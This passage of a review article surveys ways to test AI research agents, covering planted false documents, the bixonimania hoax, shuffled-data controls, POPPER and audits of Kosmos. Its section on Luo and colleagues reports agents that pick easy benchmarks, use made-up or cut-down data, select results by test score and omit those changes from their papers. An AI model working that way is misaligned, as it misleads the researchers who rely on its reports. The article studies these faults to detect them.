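| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
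| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 6% | 61% |

Qwen3-32B lost the fewest points only because it could solve few of the tasks to begin with.

With the false document present, GPT-5.4 still retrieved at least one true record on every task. But it made an average of 4.5 searches, down from 7.1 without the document, and collected a complete set of records on only 16 tasks, down from 45. In a few runs that the researchers read closely, it gave the false answer even after retrieving records that contradicted it.

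When GPT-5.4 received all the records at once and didn't need to search, it solved all 100 tasks without the false document and 91 with it. The main weakness therefore seems to be deciding when to stop searching.

Another variation comes close to the missing comparison with a true document. The researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the correct answer as plainly as the false report stated the wrong one. GPT-5.4 then solved 63 tasks, compared with 12 in the same set of tests without the true report. That is a large gain, but an agent that chose between the two reports at random would have solved about 50.

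A general instruction to verify evidence raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28. Instructions that also distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 64 or 67. Those instructions nearly told the agent which document to distrust, so the larger gain is less impressive than it looks. Outside the test, a published summary is sometimes more reliable than an agent's own reconstruction from the records.

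### Obeying a premise and believing a source

Some tests count an answer as correct when it follows a false text. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark first released in 2024, gives a model a passage and a question about it. Its nearly 5,000 items are of three kinds. In some, the passage lacks the answer, and the model should reply that the answer is unknown. In others, two documents disagree, and the model should report the conflict. In the remaining thousand or so, the passage contradicts common knowledge, and the model should answer as the passage does. For example, if the moon is made of marshmallows in the passage, as in the benchmark's title, the correct answer is "marshmallows".

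Models did particularly badly on this last kind. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that they often reverted to common knowledge, and suggests this is because developers mostly train models to be accurate about the world. Ming and colleagues also found that larger models were not necessarily more faithful to the passage.

A model that accepts the claims of a false document placed among its sources fails the test, because the user wants to know what is true and the document is one piece of evidence. Accepting the claims is correct when the user stipulates them as a premise and asks what they imply. The model should therefore respond differently to the same false paper about M in the two tests.

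| Instruction | Correct response |
|---|---|
| "Assume this paper is right. What might M do to nerve scarring?" | Reason from the premise that M lowers E |
| "What effect of M does this paper report?" | Answer that the paper reports a fall in E |
| "Does M lower E?" | Weigh the paper against the other measurements and answer no |
| "Answer from the documents supplied: does M lower E?" | Unclear |

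A test with the last instruction can't show whether a system accepted the paper's claims or only followed the instruction. Researchers should word the instruction so that only one response is correct, and report that wording with the adoption rate. Most of the tests by Zhu and colleagues meet this standard, because the systems were given ordinary research questions and found the false documents while searching. The test of Gemini Deep Research is less clear, because the system received the documents as files and may have treated them as material the user wanted it to rely on.

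The same distinction applies to the experiment with altered gene data described earlier. Zhang and Li gave agents credit for following reversed evidence because the question was what those data showed.

The distinction matters most when a user may act on the answer. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues ask models to compare medical treatments using false evidence presented as clinical trials. Accepting a stipulated premise is useful in a classroom exercise, but a doctor choosing a treatment would want to know that the evidence was false.

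Two of the three parts of FaithEval avoid this problem, because saying that an answer is missing and reporting a conflict are correct in both tasks. *Thomson* (2026), which uses the benchmark partly for its relevance to legal work, includes only those two. Training a model to score well on the third part could make it more likely to accept false documents, unless it also learns to tell the two tasks apart.

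### An invented disease

Research systems also encounter false documents outside closed pools. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, in which too much blue light from screens supposedly turned people's eyelids pink. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted to a server without peer review). Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts what happened, drawing on Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 report in *Nature*.

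The team made the hoax easy to spot. *Bixonimania* (2024), the second preprint, describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". The lead author's name means roughly "lying loser". A reader who missed the jokes might still have noticed that the "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red.

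In April 2024, before this preprint appeared, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. The chatbots probably found it by searching the web, since developers rarely train and release a new model within a few weeks.

People repeated it too. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a November 2024 paper on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and said that research on its mechanism was under way. The journal has since retracted the paper.

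For well over a year, anyone who looked up bixonimania could find a peer-reviewed paper that seemed to confirm the preprints. A system that accepts a claim only when two sources support it might have accepted this one, unless it followed the later paper's citation and found that both sources came from the same invention.

The published accounts of the episode give examples of chatbots' answers but don't report what share of answers treated the disease as real. Some of the answers came from asking about bixonimania by name. Nobody had used the word before the hoax, so a search for it would have led mainly to the hoax.

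A preprint about a fake disease shows why researchers should keep false documents in a closed pool. A public preprint server posted it, credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, on 6 May 2024 and withdrew it on 10 April 2026. A claim about the disease entered a study of real patients.

### A literature short of failures

Most false conclusions in the literature are not hoaxes. They are results that chance or bias made look like successes, which journals publish more readily than failures. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that research systems inherit this bias and could make it worse. Chauhan measures it with the null result gap, where a null result is one that finds no effect:

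null result gap = share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful − share of them that are true

For psychology, Chauhan assumes that published papers report success for 92% of their hypotheses. About 36% of the studies held up in the 2015 replication project described earlier, so the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. For drug discovery, Chauhan puts the gap at roughly 0.60, partly because one attempt to reproduce 53 landmark studies succeeded for only 11. A replication project in cancer biology suggests a gap of about 0.35.

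These are meant as rough estimates. Using that project's own figure of 97% for the original studies would make the psychology gap 0.61. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because the second study may have been too small or may have differed in an important way. If some of those findings are true, the gap is smaller. Chauhan chose these fields because their replication records are unusually well documented, and doesn't claim that they represent all of science.

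Chauhan then argues that a research system can widen the gap at three stages. Its searches favour positive papers, it writes them up with too much confidence, and its automated reviewers prefer confident claims. Chauhan gives the stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which makes

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Chauhan chose these multipliers after looking at related studies, including one in which language models overgeneralised scientific findings in 26% to 73% of their summaries. No one measured the multipliers in a research system. With lower values of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1, their product is 1.52.

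The calculation can't test whether systems amplify the bias, because Chauhan defines each multiplier as at least 1. A system that deliberately searched for failed replications might reduce the bias, which the formula can't represent. The first multiplier also rests partly on a study of which results get published, an effect already included in the null result gap. The figure of 2.18 is best read as an illustration of how small biases could compound.

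Chauhan's example of ego depletion, the idea that using willpower on one task leaves less for the next, is more useful for designing a test. Many early papers supported the idea, but in 2016 a large study across several laboratories found little evidence for it. A system that retrieved only the early papers might propose new ways to improve self-control based on an effect that may not exist. No single document would be responsible, and each might be an honest report of what its authors found.

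Researchers could build a test from cases like this. They would collect published findings that later failed to replicate, along with similar findings that held up, and give the system the original papers and the replications in one pool. Original papers whose findings failed to replicate would serve as the false documents, and those whose findings held up as the true ones, so no one would have to write either kind. The replications would have to be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise it could rely on what it learned in training about which findings had failed.

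### From copied errors to new ones

A test using real but mistaken papers might produce a very different adoption rate from one using planted documents. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that all five models could recognise as misleading, which removed the most deceptive ones. An honest mistake by a good laboratory may be much harder to detect, so systems might adopt it more often. But each planted document answered the user's exact question, which few mistaken papers do. The published results don't show which difference matters more.

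An adoption rate also doesn't show how often a system reports false conclusions in ordinary use, because that depends on how often it encounters a false document. If 5% of research questions led it to a false document, an adoption rate of 55% would put a false conclusion in about 3% of reports. If 40% of questions did, as might happen in a field with many unreliable findings, 22% of reports would contain one.

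A bigger limitation for new claims is that the false document in both experiments stated the conclusion, so the system only had to copy it. A system that combines findings into a new claim might be more likely to catch a false finding, because it has to examine how the findings fit together. It might also be less likely to catch it, because it may not recheck a finding it has already accepted as a premise.

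To test this, the researchers should have the false paper report only that M lowers E, then ask the system which compounds might reduce nerve scarring. They then count how often the system accepts that M lowers E and, when it does, how often it goes on to claim that M reduces scarring. If it accepted the false finding in 55% of runs and made the scarring claim in 80% of those, it would make the scarring claim in 44% of all runs.

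That claim could still be true, because M might reduce scarring through something other than E. The researchers should therefore choose a compound that has already failed to reduce scarring in an unpublished experiment. Each run that endorses M would then contain a new, false claim with a known cause, and judges could rate whether those claims look original. Giving the system a true paper about compound N, which did reduce scarring in the same experiment, would show how often it draws the right conclusion from a sound premise.

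## Giving the system data with no effect to find

A system that analyses data can make a false claim even when its sources are sound, by mistaking chance variation for an effect. Researchers use negative controls to measure how often this happens. They give the system data with no effect to find, so any effect it reports is a false positive.

For compound K, researchers would shuffle the "treated" and "untreated" labels many times and rerun the system after each shuffle, because a single shuffle may produce a large difference by chance.

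Shuffling is one of several ways to build such a test.

| Control | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled data | Reassign labels or values at random | Also removes patterns that could mislead the system in real data |
| Random genes | Compare the genes a system picked with genes drawn at random | Tests the finished claim, not the system that made it |
| Simulated data | Generate numbers with no effect built in | May be simpler than real data, or contain accidental patterns |
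| Invented tasks | Write a new problem whose answer can't be in the training data | May not resemble real research |

### Rerunning the whole system

A control should include the choice of which result to report, as Kamitani and Shirakawa advise. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that choice matters. The researchers took real databases, such as one of Amazon reviews, and randomly assigned a "treatment" that had no effect. Eleven language models then estimated the effect. Each had ten rounds to change which background variables it adjusted for, and saw the new estimate and confidence interval every time.

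When the models chose which analysis to report, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 11.1% of experiments, compared with 7.5% for the first analysis, which each model chose before seeing any results. A control that checked only the first analysis would have missed about a third of the false positives. Ten independent attempts, each with a 7.5% false-positive rate, would have produced at least one false positive 54% of the time, so these attempts were far from independent, probably because they all used the same outcomes.

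He and colleagues then split each experiment into batches. The model had to fix its analysis of each batch before seeing the outcomes, but could then use those outcomes to improve its analysis of the next batch. The false-positive rate fell to 6.8%, and every batch still counted towards the final estimate. The method works like a series of small registered predictions, but it requires a randomised experiment in which researchers know each subject's chance of treatment.

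In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) reran a whole agent on shuffled data. They gave the agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent analysed each dataset 100 times unaltered and 100 times with every column shuffled. The researchers trusted a "yes" only if the average answer on the real data was above 50 and the two sets of answers overlapped by less than 0.2, on a scale where 1 means they are identical.

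Five datasets passed both tests. Another five averaged below 50 on the real data, so the agent's answers already leaned towards no. The shuffled data changed the verdict only for a dataset about Californian schools, where the answers averaged 55.8 but the overlap was 0.28. A dataset about mortgages had a slightly lower average, 53.5, but passed with an overlap of 0.10. A single run of the agent could have returned a "yes" on any of the 11 datasets.

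On the shuffled data, the agent sometimes gave a strong "yes" because it misunderstood statistical significance. At other times it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Asking an agent how stable the conclusion was didn't help much, since on shuffled data its estimates of how often a repeat would give a higher answer had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual frequency.

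Systems can also run their own controls. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark for discovery agents, awards three points for a no-signal control such as random labels. But if an agent tests only its final method, the control doesn't cover how it chose that method. The agent may also ignore the control's result, as Fujimura's agent did in run 018 when scrambled data worked as well as the real data.

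### False alarms and missed effects

A system that never reports an effect has a false-positive rate of zero. Researchers therefore also need datasets with a real effect, to measure the system's power, or detection rate.

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured how often agents reported an effect when there was none and how often they detected a real one. Agents received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and decided whether they could forecast returns better than the historical average. In 110 datasets, nothing predicted returns. In 80 others, one predictor explained 1% of the variation in returns. Liu then added an instruction to report success only if the agent would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level after accounting for everything it had tried.

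The last two columns of the table give the likelihood ratios for a "yes" and a "no", calculated from Liu's rates.

| | False positives | Detection | Effect of a "yes" on the odds | Effect of a "no" on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | × 2.2 | × 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with the 5% rule | 3% | 45% | × 15 | × 0.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 59% | × 3 | × 0.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with the 5% rule | 0% | 6% | no false positives to compare | × 0.9 |
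| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 71% | × 1.7 | × 0.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, with the 5% rule | 1% | 15% | × 15 | × 0.9 |
| Standard statistical test | 8% | 56% | × 7 | × 0.5 |

Sol with the rule did best in the table on false positives, but it missed 94% of the real predictors, so a "no" from it is almost no evidence that a predictor has no effect. The factors of 15 are rough because they rest on three false positives for Opus and one for Terra.

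Without the rule, Opus and Terra found more real predictors than the standard test but also produced many more false positives. When Liu loosened the test until its false-positive rate matched each agent's, none of these three agents was clearly better than the test. The simulated predictors had the simple kind of effect that the test is designed to detect, so agents might do better where effects are more complicated.

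The wording of the prompt also changed the answers. In a separate experiment on a mix of datasets with and without a real signal, Terra reported success in 68% of datasets with a neutral prompt, 87% with a sentence stating that earlier research had found a genuine signal, and 34% with a sentence stating that success was very unlikely. A control with a neutral prompt would therefore underestimate the false-positive rate for users who tell the system what they hope to find.

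Systems that can answer "uncertain" can also miss effects by giving that answer too often. The benchmark *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tested whether teams of AI agents that criticise and try to refute claims make fewer false discoveries. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, the teams answered "uncertain" so often that they missed many more true claims. In many conditions the researchers couldn't calculate a false discovery rate, the share of approved claims that are false.

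GPT-5.4 made the opposite error and approved nearly everything, with a false discovery rate of 75%. A system that approved every claim would have a rate equal to the share of false claims in the test, so this figure may reflect the mix of claims more than the model's judgment. Having a model repeatedly revise its own work raised the false discovery rate for every model tested.

Answering "uncertain" is often right. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) argue in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that an unsupported scientific conclusion can do more harm than none. Researchers can run the rat experiment if the system is uncertain about K, but a system that is uncertain about all 1,000 compounds in a collection hasn't helped them choose which to test. In this invented example, one of the 11 supported claims is false, so the false discovery rate is only 9%, but the system finds only a tenth of the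 real effects.

| | "Supported" | "Uncertain" | "Rejected" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real effects | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| 100 cases with no effect | 1 | 89 | 10 |

### E-values and POPPER

Under Liu's rule, each agent decided how to allow for its many attempts. POPPER, the system presented in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), uses a formula instead. It tests a broad hypothesis through its measurable implications. One AI agent sees descriptions of the datasets, but not the data, and proposes an implication and a test. A language model checks that the test is relevant. Another agent then writes and runs code that calculates a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect.

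POPPER converts each p-value to an e-value and multiplies the e-values. An e-value is a number, zero or higher, whose average is at most 1 when there is no effect. It can be thought of as the winnings from a bet. Suppose someone starts with £1 and bets that a coin favours heads. Each head multiplies the money by 1.5 and each tail by 0.5. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so the gambler expects to gain nothing. Six heads in a row would turn £1 into 1.5⁶, or about £11.39.

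With a fair coin, the chance of ever reaching £10 is at most one in ten. This follows from Ville's inequality. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that this inequality limits false positives however long the testing continues. POPPER can check the total after each test and stop when it reaches 10, while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 10%. Repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value and stopping when it falls below the significance threshold does not limit false positives in this way.

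The conversion formula is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

If κ = 0.5, the formula for converting a p-value to an e-value becomes e = 0.5/√p. When there is no effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of e is 1. A p-value of 0.05 gives an e-value of only 2.2, and a single test needs p = 0.0025 to reach 10, because being able to stop at any time requires stronger evidence.

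As an example, Huang and colleagues test whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2 (IL-2), an immune signal. They report the p-values and running totals. Setting κ = 0.5 reproduces those totals if the failed third test counts as 0.5.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the IL-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70 activity rise and fall with that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
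| Do variants that change ZAP70 activity also change the IL-2 pathway? | Test failed | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do people with rare ZAP70 variants differ in related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

The total passed 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

The method works only if every effect tested must be absent when the main effect is absent. For example, K could lower enzyme E without affecting scarring. The tissue test for ZAP70 seems to have the same problem, because two immune genes could both be active in immune tissue without one regulating the other.

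To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled each column of the data separately. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 10%. The table gives results for DiscoveryBench, a set of published hypotheses from six fields, and for the IL-2 genes.

| Method | DiscoveryBench: false positives | DiscoveryBench: detection | IL-2: false positives | IL-2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10% | 64% | 8% | 58% |
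| POPPER without the relevance check | 13% | 61% | 34% | 90% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method in place of e-values | 31% | 74% | 26% | 80% |
| A coding agent alone (ReAct) | 8% | 38% | 0% | 1% |

Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent and doesn't account for stopping when the result looks good. The coding agent made no false claims about IL-2 but found almost none of the true claims.

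These results came from runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER's false-positive rate for IL-2 was 78%, even though the formula was the same. The formula can limit errors only if the p-values are valid, and misinterpreted p-values were the most common cause of the failures the researchers examined.

Shuffling every column also makes the control easier than real research. It removes the misleading correlation between two immune genes along with any real effect, so errors caused by such correlations don't show up in the false-positive rate. The control also wouldn't reveal whether a model had memorized a dataset and used that to choose tests that would succeed, because those tests no longer succeed after shuffling. Huang and colleagues recommend using data that the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

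### Kosmos and random genes

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) audited three radiation hypotheses generated by Kosmos, the research system described at the start. They reconstructed each analysis and asked how often randomly chosen genes would do as well. They judged one hypothesis false, found good support for part of another, and called the third uncertain.

The hypothesis they judged false was that the activity of five DNA-damage genes before radiation predicts how strongly cells later respond through p53, a protein that reacts to such damage. Across four types of cell, the correlation was −0.40, and 75.6% of random five-gene sets had a correlation at least as strong in either direction. "Unsupported" might be a fairer verdict than "false", because four cell types are too few for any result to meet the usual 5% threshold. Four types can be ranked in only 24 ways, and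 two of those give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, so chance would produce one of these one time in 12.

Kosmos also proposed two genes that might predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. The activity of one, OGT, had a correlation of 0.23 with that response, but 34% of random genes had a correlation at least as strong. For the other, CDO1, the correlation was 0.70 across 16 types of cell, and only 39 of 10,000 random genes did at least as well (p = 0.0039).

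CDO1 was the audit's clearest success, but its p-value is valid only if Kosmos didn't pick the gene for its high correlation in these data. A search through 10,000 genes would turn up dozens that correlate this strongly. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos. They also suggest that Kosmos drew on papers about metabolism and stress, which would have narrowed its search. A full control would be to shuffle the radiation responses among the cell types, run Kosmos again, and measure the correlation for the gene it chose.

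The uncertain hypothesis was that the average activity of 12 genes predicts when prostate cancer will return after treatment. Nusrat and Nusrat compared this signature with 5,000 random 12-gene signatures, using data from 248 patients. The signature did unusually well on the concordance index (0.613, p = 0.0166) but not on the hazard ratio (2.46, p = 0.3738).

The concordance index is the share of patient pairs in which the patient with the higher score relapses first, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Guessing would give 0.5. The hazard ratio is the factor by which the risk of relapse rises when the score goes up by one unit, so it also depends on how widely the scores are spread. If two signatures rank the patients identically, they have the same concordance, even if one has scores from 6 to 8 and the other from 6 to 7. But one unit is half the range on the first scale and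 the whole range on the second, so a hazard ratio of 2.46 on the first becomes 2.46², or about 6, on the second.

A random signature with a narrow spread of scores could have a large hazard ratio even if it ranked patients poorly. Nusrat and Nusrat describe no adjustment for spread, so this may explain some of the disagreement. They suggest instead that the 12 genes partly reflect how fast the cells divide, as many random sets do. Dividing each signature's scores by their standard deviation would make the comparison fairer.

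### An invented task and four faults

Researchers can use random genes to test a claim after a system has made it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied how two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, arrive at their results. They invented a task so that neither system could have learned the answers in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting it, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The two systems had to develop a method for learning such rules, test it and write a paper.

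| Possible fault | Test | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Offer 20 datasets of hidden difficulty, with the best previous score on each | Chose the first four on the list in 82% of its selections | The share of easy datasets rose from 18% to 47% when it could see the scores |
| Training on test data | Corrupt 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that honest accuracy should stay near 80% or 70% | No sign of this, but two of 20 runs used a subset or made-up data | No sign of this, but five of 20 runs used a subset or made-up data |
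| Reporting only the flattering measure | Define two equally good measures and corrupt the data so that one looks worse | Choice depended mainly on the order in which the prompt listed them | Often replaced them with measures of its own |
| Choosing results by test score | Reverse the test scores of five candidate studies, leaving the training and validation scores alone | Chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores 10% of the time, up from 1% | Chose it 49% of the time, up from 0% |

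The corrupted labels work as a negative control because they contain nothing to learn. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs where the limit should have been about 80% or 70%. It had replaced or cut down the dataset rather than trained on the test data, and it sometimes left this change out of its papers.

The last row shows a more serious problem. A test score is a fair measure of a method only if it played no part in choosing the method. Both systems used test scores to help choose which study to pursue or report, which favored studies that happened to score well.

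Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these faults in finished projects. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The researchers had planted some of the rarer faults themselves.

| Material available to the auditor | Faults detected | Sound projects wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 47% | 44% | 51% |
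| The paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 74% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. It did much better with the logs and code, but still flagged almost a third of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of its warnings would be correct. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with AI-generated papers, which seems sensible even if people use the auditor's warnings only to decide where to look.

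### Right results, wrong reasons

A system can find a real effect and give the wrong explanation for it. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism". The evidence comes from a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. An AI agent had to find out whether the arrival times of light could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons.

One way to tell muons from electrons is to measure the share of light that arrives within a nanosecond of the first flash, which is higher for muons. Three agents instead measured the share that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event. At 10 metres, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so the agents concluded that light from electrons arrives in a sharper initial burst.

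In fact, muons produce the sharper burst. The detector received 37% of the muon light within the first nanosecond, compared with 17% of the electron light. The agents' measure made the electron burst look sharper because electrons produced about eight times as much light at this distance, so a few late flashes were more likely to stretch the event and lengthen its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produced little light, both shares were 51%.

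Eulig found results that looked right but had a wrong explanation in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini models. The conference abstract of *Position* gives 4 of 8 for Gemini, but the full paper excludes one run because its result didn't hold up when recalculated. Eulig also gave five agents the correct measure, and all five used it properly. The runs show that this error occurs, but there are too few to show how often, and only Eulig classified them.

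The proposed check is to turn the explanation into a prediction about conditions that the agent didn't use to support it, then test that prediction. This exposed four of the seven errors. Eulig found the other three by recalculating the results with the correct measure, which researchers wouldn't have for a new discovery. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so they may do worse on new cases. Passing the prediction test also doesn't prove an explanation right, since a wrong one can make some correct predictions.

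Researchers could test K in rats bred without enzyme E. If K reduces scarring only by lowering E, it should not reduce scarring in these rats. If their scarring still decreases, K works but the system's explanation is wrong or incomplete.

### Fields without a clean null

In some fields, it is hard to create data that are certain to contain no effect. Liu first built simulated returns by reusing shocks from real market data. Some of the agents' forecasting models detected repeated sequences in these data and used them to predict what came next. This made returns that were meant to be unpredictable partly predictable, so Liu based the main error rates on newly generated random numbers.

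Random genes aren't a perfect comparison either. The expression levels of genes that work together tend to rise and fall together, while those of 12 genes drawn at random are usually less correlated. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge this and suggest using random sets that preserve more of this structure.

With enough data, almost any two things may show some slight relationship, so "no effect" can be the wrong standard. Rewolinski and colleagues also tried a version in which the variables explained 1% of the variation in the outcome, and required the real data to show a clearly stronger relationship. Two datasets, on football and mortgages, that had passed the earlier test failed this one. The right threshold depends on the decision. A school considering smaller classes needs to know whether the benefit would justify the cost.

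Some claims don't rest on data that can be shuffled. A historian's explanation of why one empire fell, for example, concerns a single case, and researchers have no version of that history in which they know the proposed cause had no effect. They could test the system on an invented empire, but its error rate there might differ from its error rate on real history.

Shuffling can also make a control too easy. In the rat experiment, chance decides which animals receive K, so shuffled labels are a fair comparison. But suppose the system studies medical records of patients who chose to take K, and these patients were younger and healed better anyway. Shuffling the labels would spread young and old patients evenly across the two groups, removing the difference that might mislead the system. Researchers could instead ask the system whether K reduced scars that doctors measured before the patients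 started taking it. K can't have affected those scars, so a system that answers "yes" has mistaken a difference between the patients for an effect of K.

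## When incorrect results look original

Someone who asks a research system for new ideas usually keeps the ones that look most original. If false claims tend to look more original than true ones, this selection makes the results less reliable. The false-originality rate, the share of incorrect results that judges or software rate as original, measures part of this problem.

In an invented example, researchers run a system 100 times with clean sources, and every output is correct. They then run it 100 times with a false paper among its sources, and 55 outputs adopt the falsehood. Judges who don't know which outputs are which rate 20 of the 100 clean outputs and 33 of the 55 false ones as original.

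| | Correct | False | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 155 outputs | 100 | 55 | 35% |
| Rated original | 20 | 33 | 62% |
| Not rated original | 80 | 22 | 22% |

The false-originality rate, the share of false outputs labeled original, is 60% (33 of 55). Since 20% of correct outputs also get this label, it cuts the odds that an output is correct to a third. Keeping only the outputs labeled original raises the share that are false from 35% to 62%.

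The 60% means little without the matching rate for clean outputs. If the judges had also rated 60 of the 100 clean outputs as original, the share of falsehoods among the outputs rated original would have stayed at 35%.

A conclusion drawn from a false premise can be unlike anything in the literature because nobody with the right facts would have reached it. False results might therefore look more original than true ones. But no published study seems to have rated the originality of outputs built on deliberately planted falsehoods, so the real rates are unknown, and true results might look more original instead.

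### Measuring it

Judges could rate outputs from the test described earlier, in which the system reads either a false paper about compound M or a true one about compound N. They would rate the system's claims that M or N reduces nerve scarring, mixed with claims from clean runs.

The claims about N matter because both added papers contain findings new to the system, which could make any claim based on them look unusual. If the judges rated 60% of the claims about each compound as original, they would be responding to the information being new rather than to whether it was false.

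The researchers would need dozens of such pairs, because the 55 outputs about M mostly restate one claim. They would also have to define "original" in advance. If they ask only whether anyone has made the claim before, "original" is the right answer for a new false claim. The judges could then answer correctly and still produce a high false-originality rate, which would be a reason for readers not to treat newness as a sign of truth.

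### Experts, distances and AI judges

The common measures of originality do not test whether an idea is true, so in Ding and colleagues' terms they capture novelty as judged but not novelty as valid.

One way to measure originality is to have a panel of experts score each idea. Experts often disagree, even about finished papers. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of papers submitted to 46 conferences and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even an expert who correctly judges an idea to be new may be unable to tell whether it is true.

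Software can instead measure how far an idea is from existing papers. It turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts on similar subjects, and calculates how much the lists differ. "K reduces nerve scarring" and "K increases nerve scarring" would probably get almost the same score, though they can't both be true. Ding and colleagues point out that distance from earlier work shows only that an idea doesn't repeat it.

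Distance may not match what experts mean by novelty either. Bao and colleagues tested whether automated measures could pick the hypothesis that a scientist had rated as more novel in each of 5,000 pairs. Established measures, including distance, did little better than guessing.

Developers also use language models as judges, and a model's reasons can be better than its scores. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports that models' written justifications closely matched those of experts, but the models' novelty scores did not. In *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), which uses the same collection of 1,381 ideas, the models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4 out of 5 and rarely identified the least or most novel ideas. The best model scored 17.1 on a measure on which a perfect score is 100.

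AI judges also seem to favour AI-generated ideas. In the study by Bao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI-generated hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9, compared with 4.36 for those of the papers' own authors. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports that AI judges similarly preferred research questions written by models, while experts preferred questions taken from real papers. If an AI judge rated the claims in a false-originality test, this preference could raise the scores of both true and false claims.

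Some systems rank hypotheses in a tournament, in which a language model repeatedly picks the better of two. Ding and colleagues warn that a tournament amplifies whatever the judge rewards, so it adds no new kind of evidence. *NOVA-Test*, which screens hypotheses with three checks, has the same limitation. It raised the average novelty rating to 3.88, from 3.00 when a model was asked once, but these ratings are still judgements of novelty.

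Researchers can measure valid novelty when an answer already exists, for example in a later paper or a dataset. For a claim with no such answer and no quick test, Ding and colleagues conclude that someone has to do the research.

### Forty-three ideas, carried out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to each carry out one idea for a new way of prompting language models. The ideas were assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of them, and human experts the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method.

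Experts had already scored the ideas alone from 1 to 10. A second group scored the finished projects, and neither group knew which ideas came from the AI system.

| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
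| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments and lower on every measure afterwards. With only 43 ideas, the final gap could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that chance explains why the AI ideas' scores fell more. A harsher second group of reviewers would not explain the larger fall either, because the human ideas kept nearly the same scores on three of the four measures.

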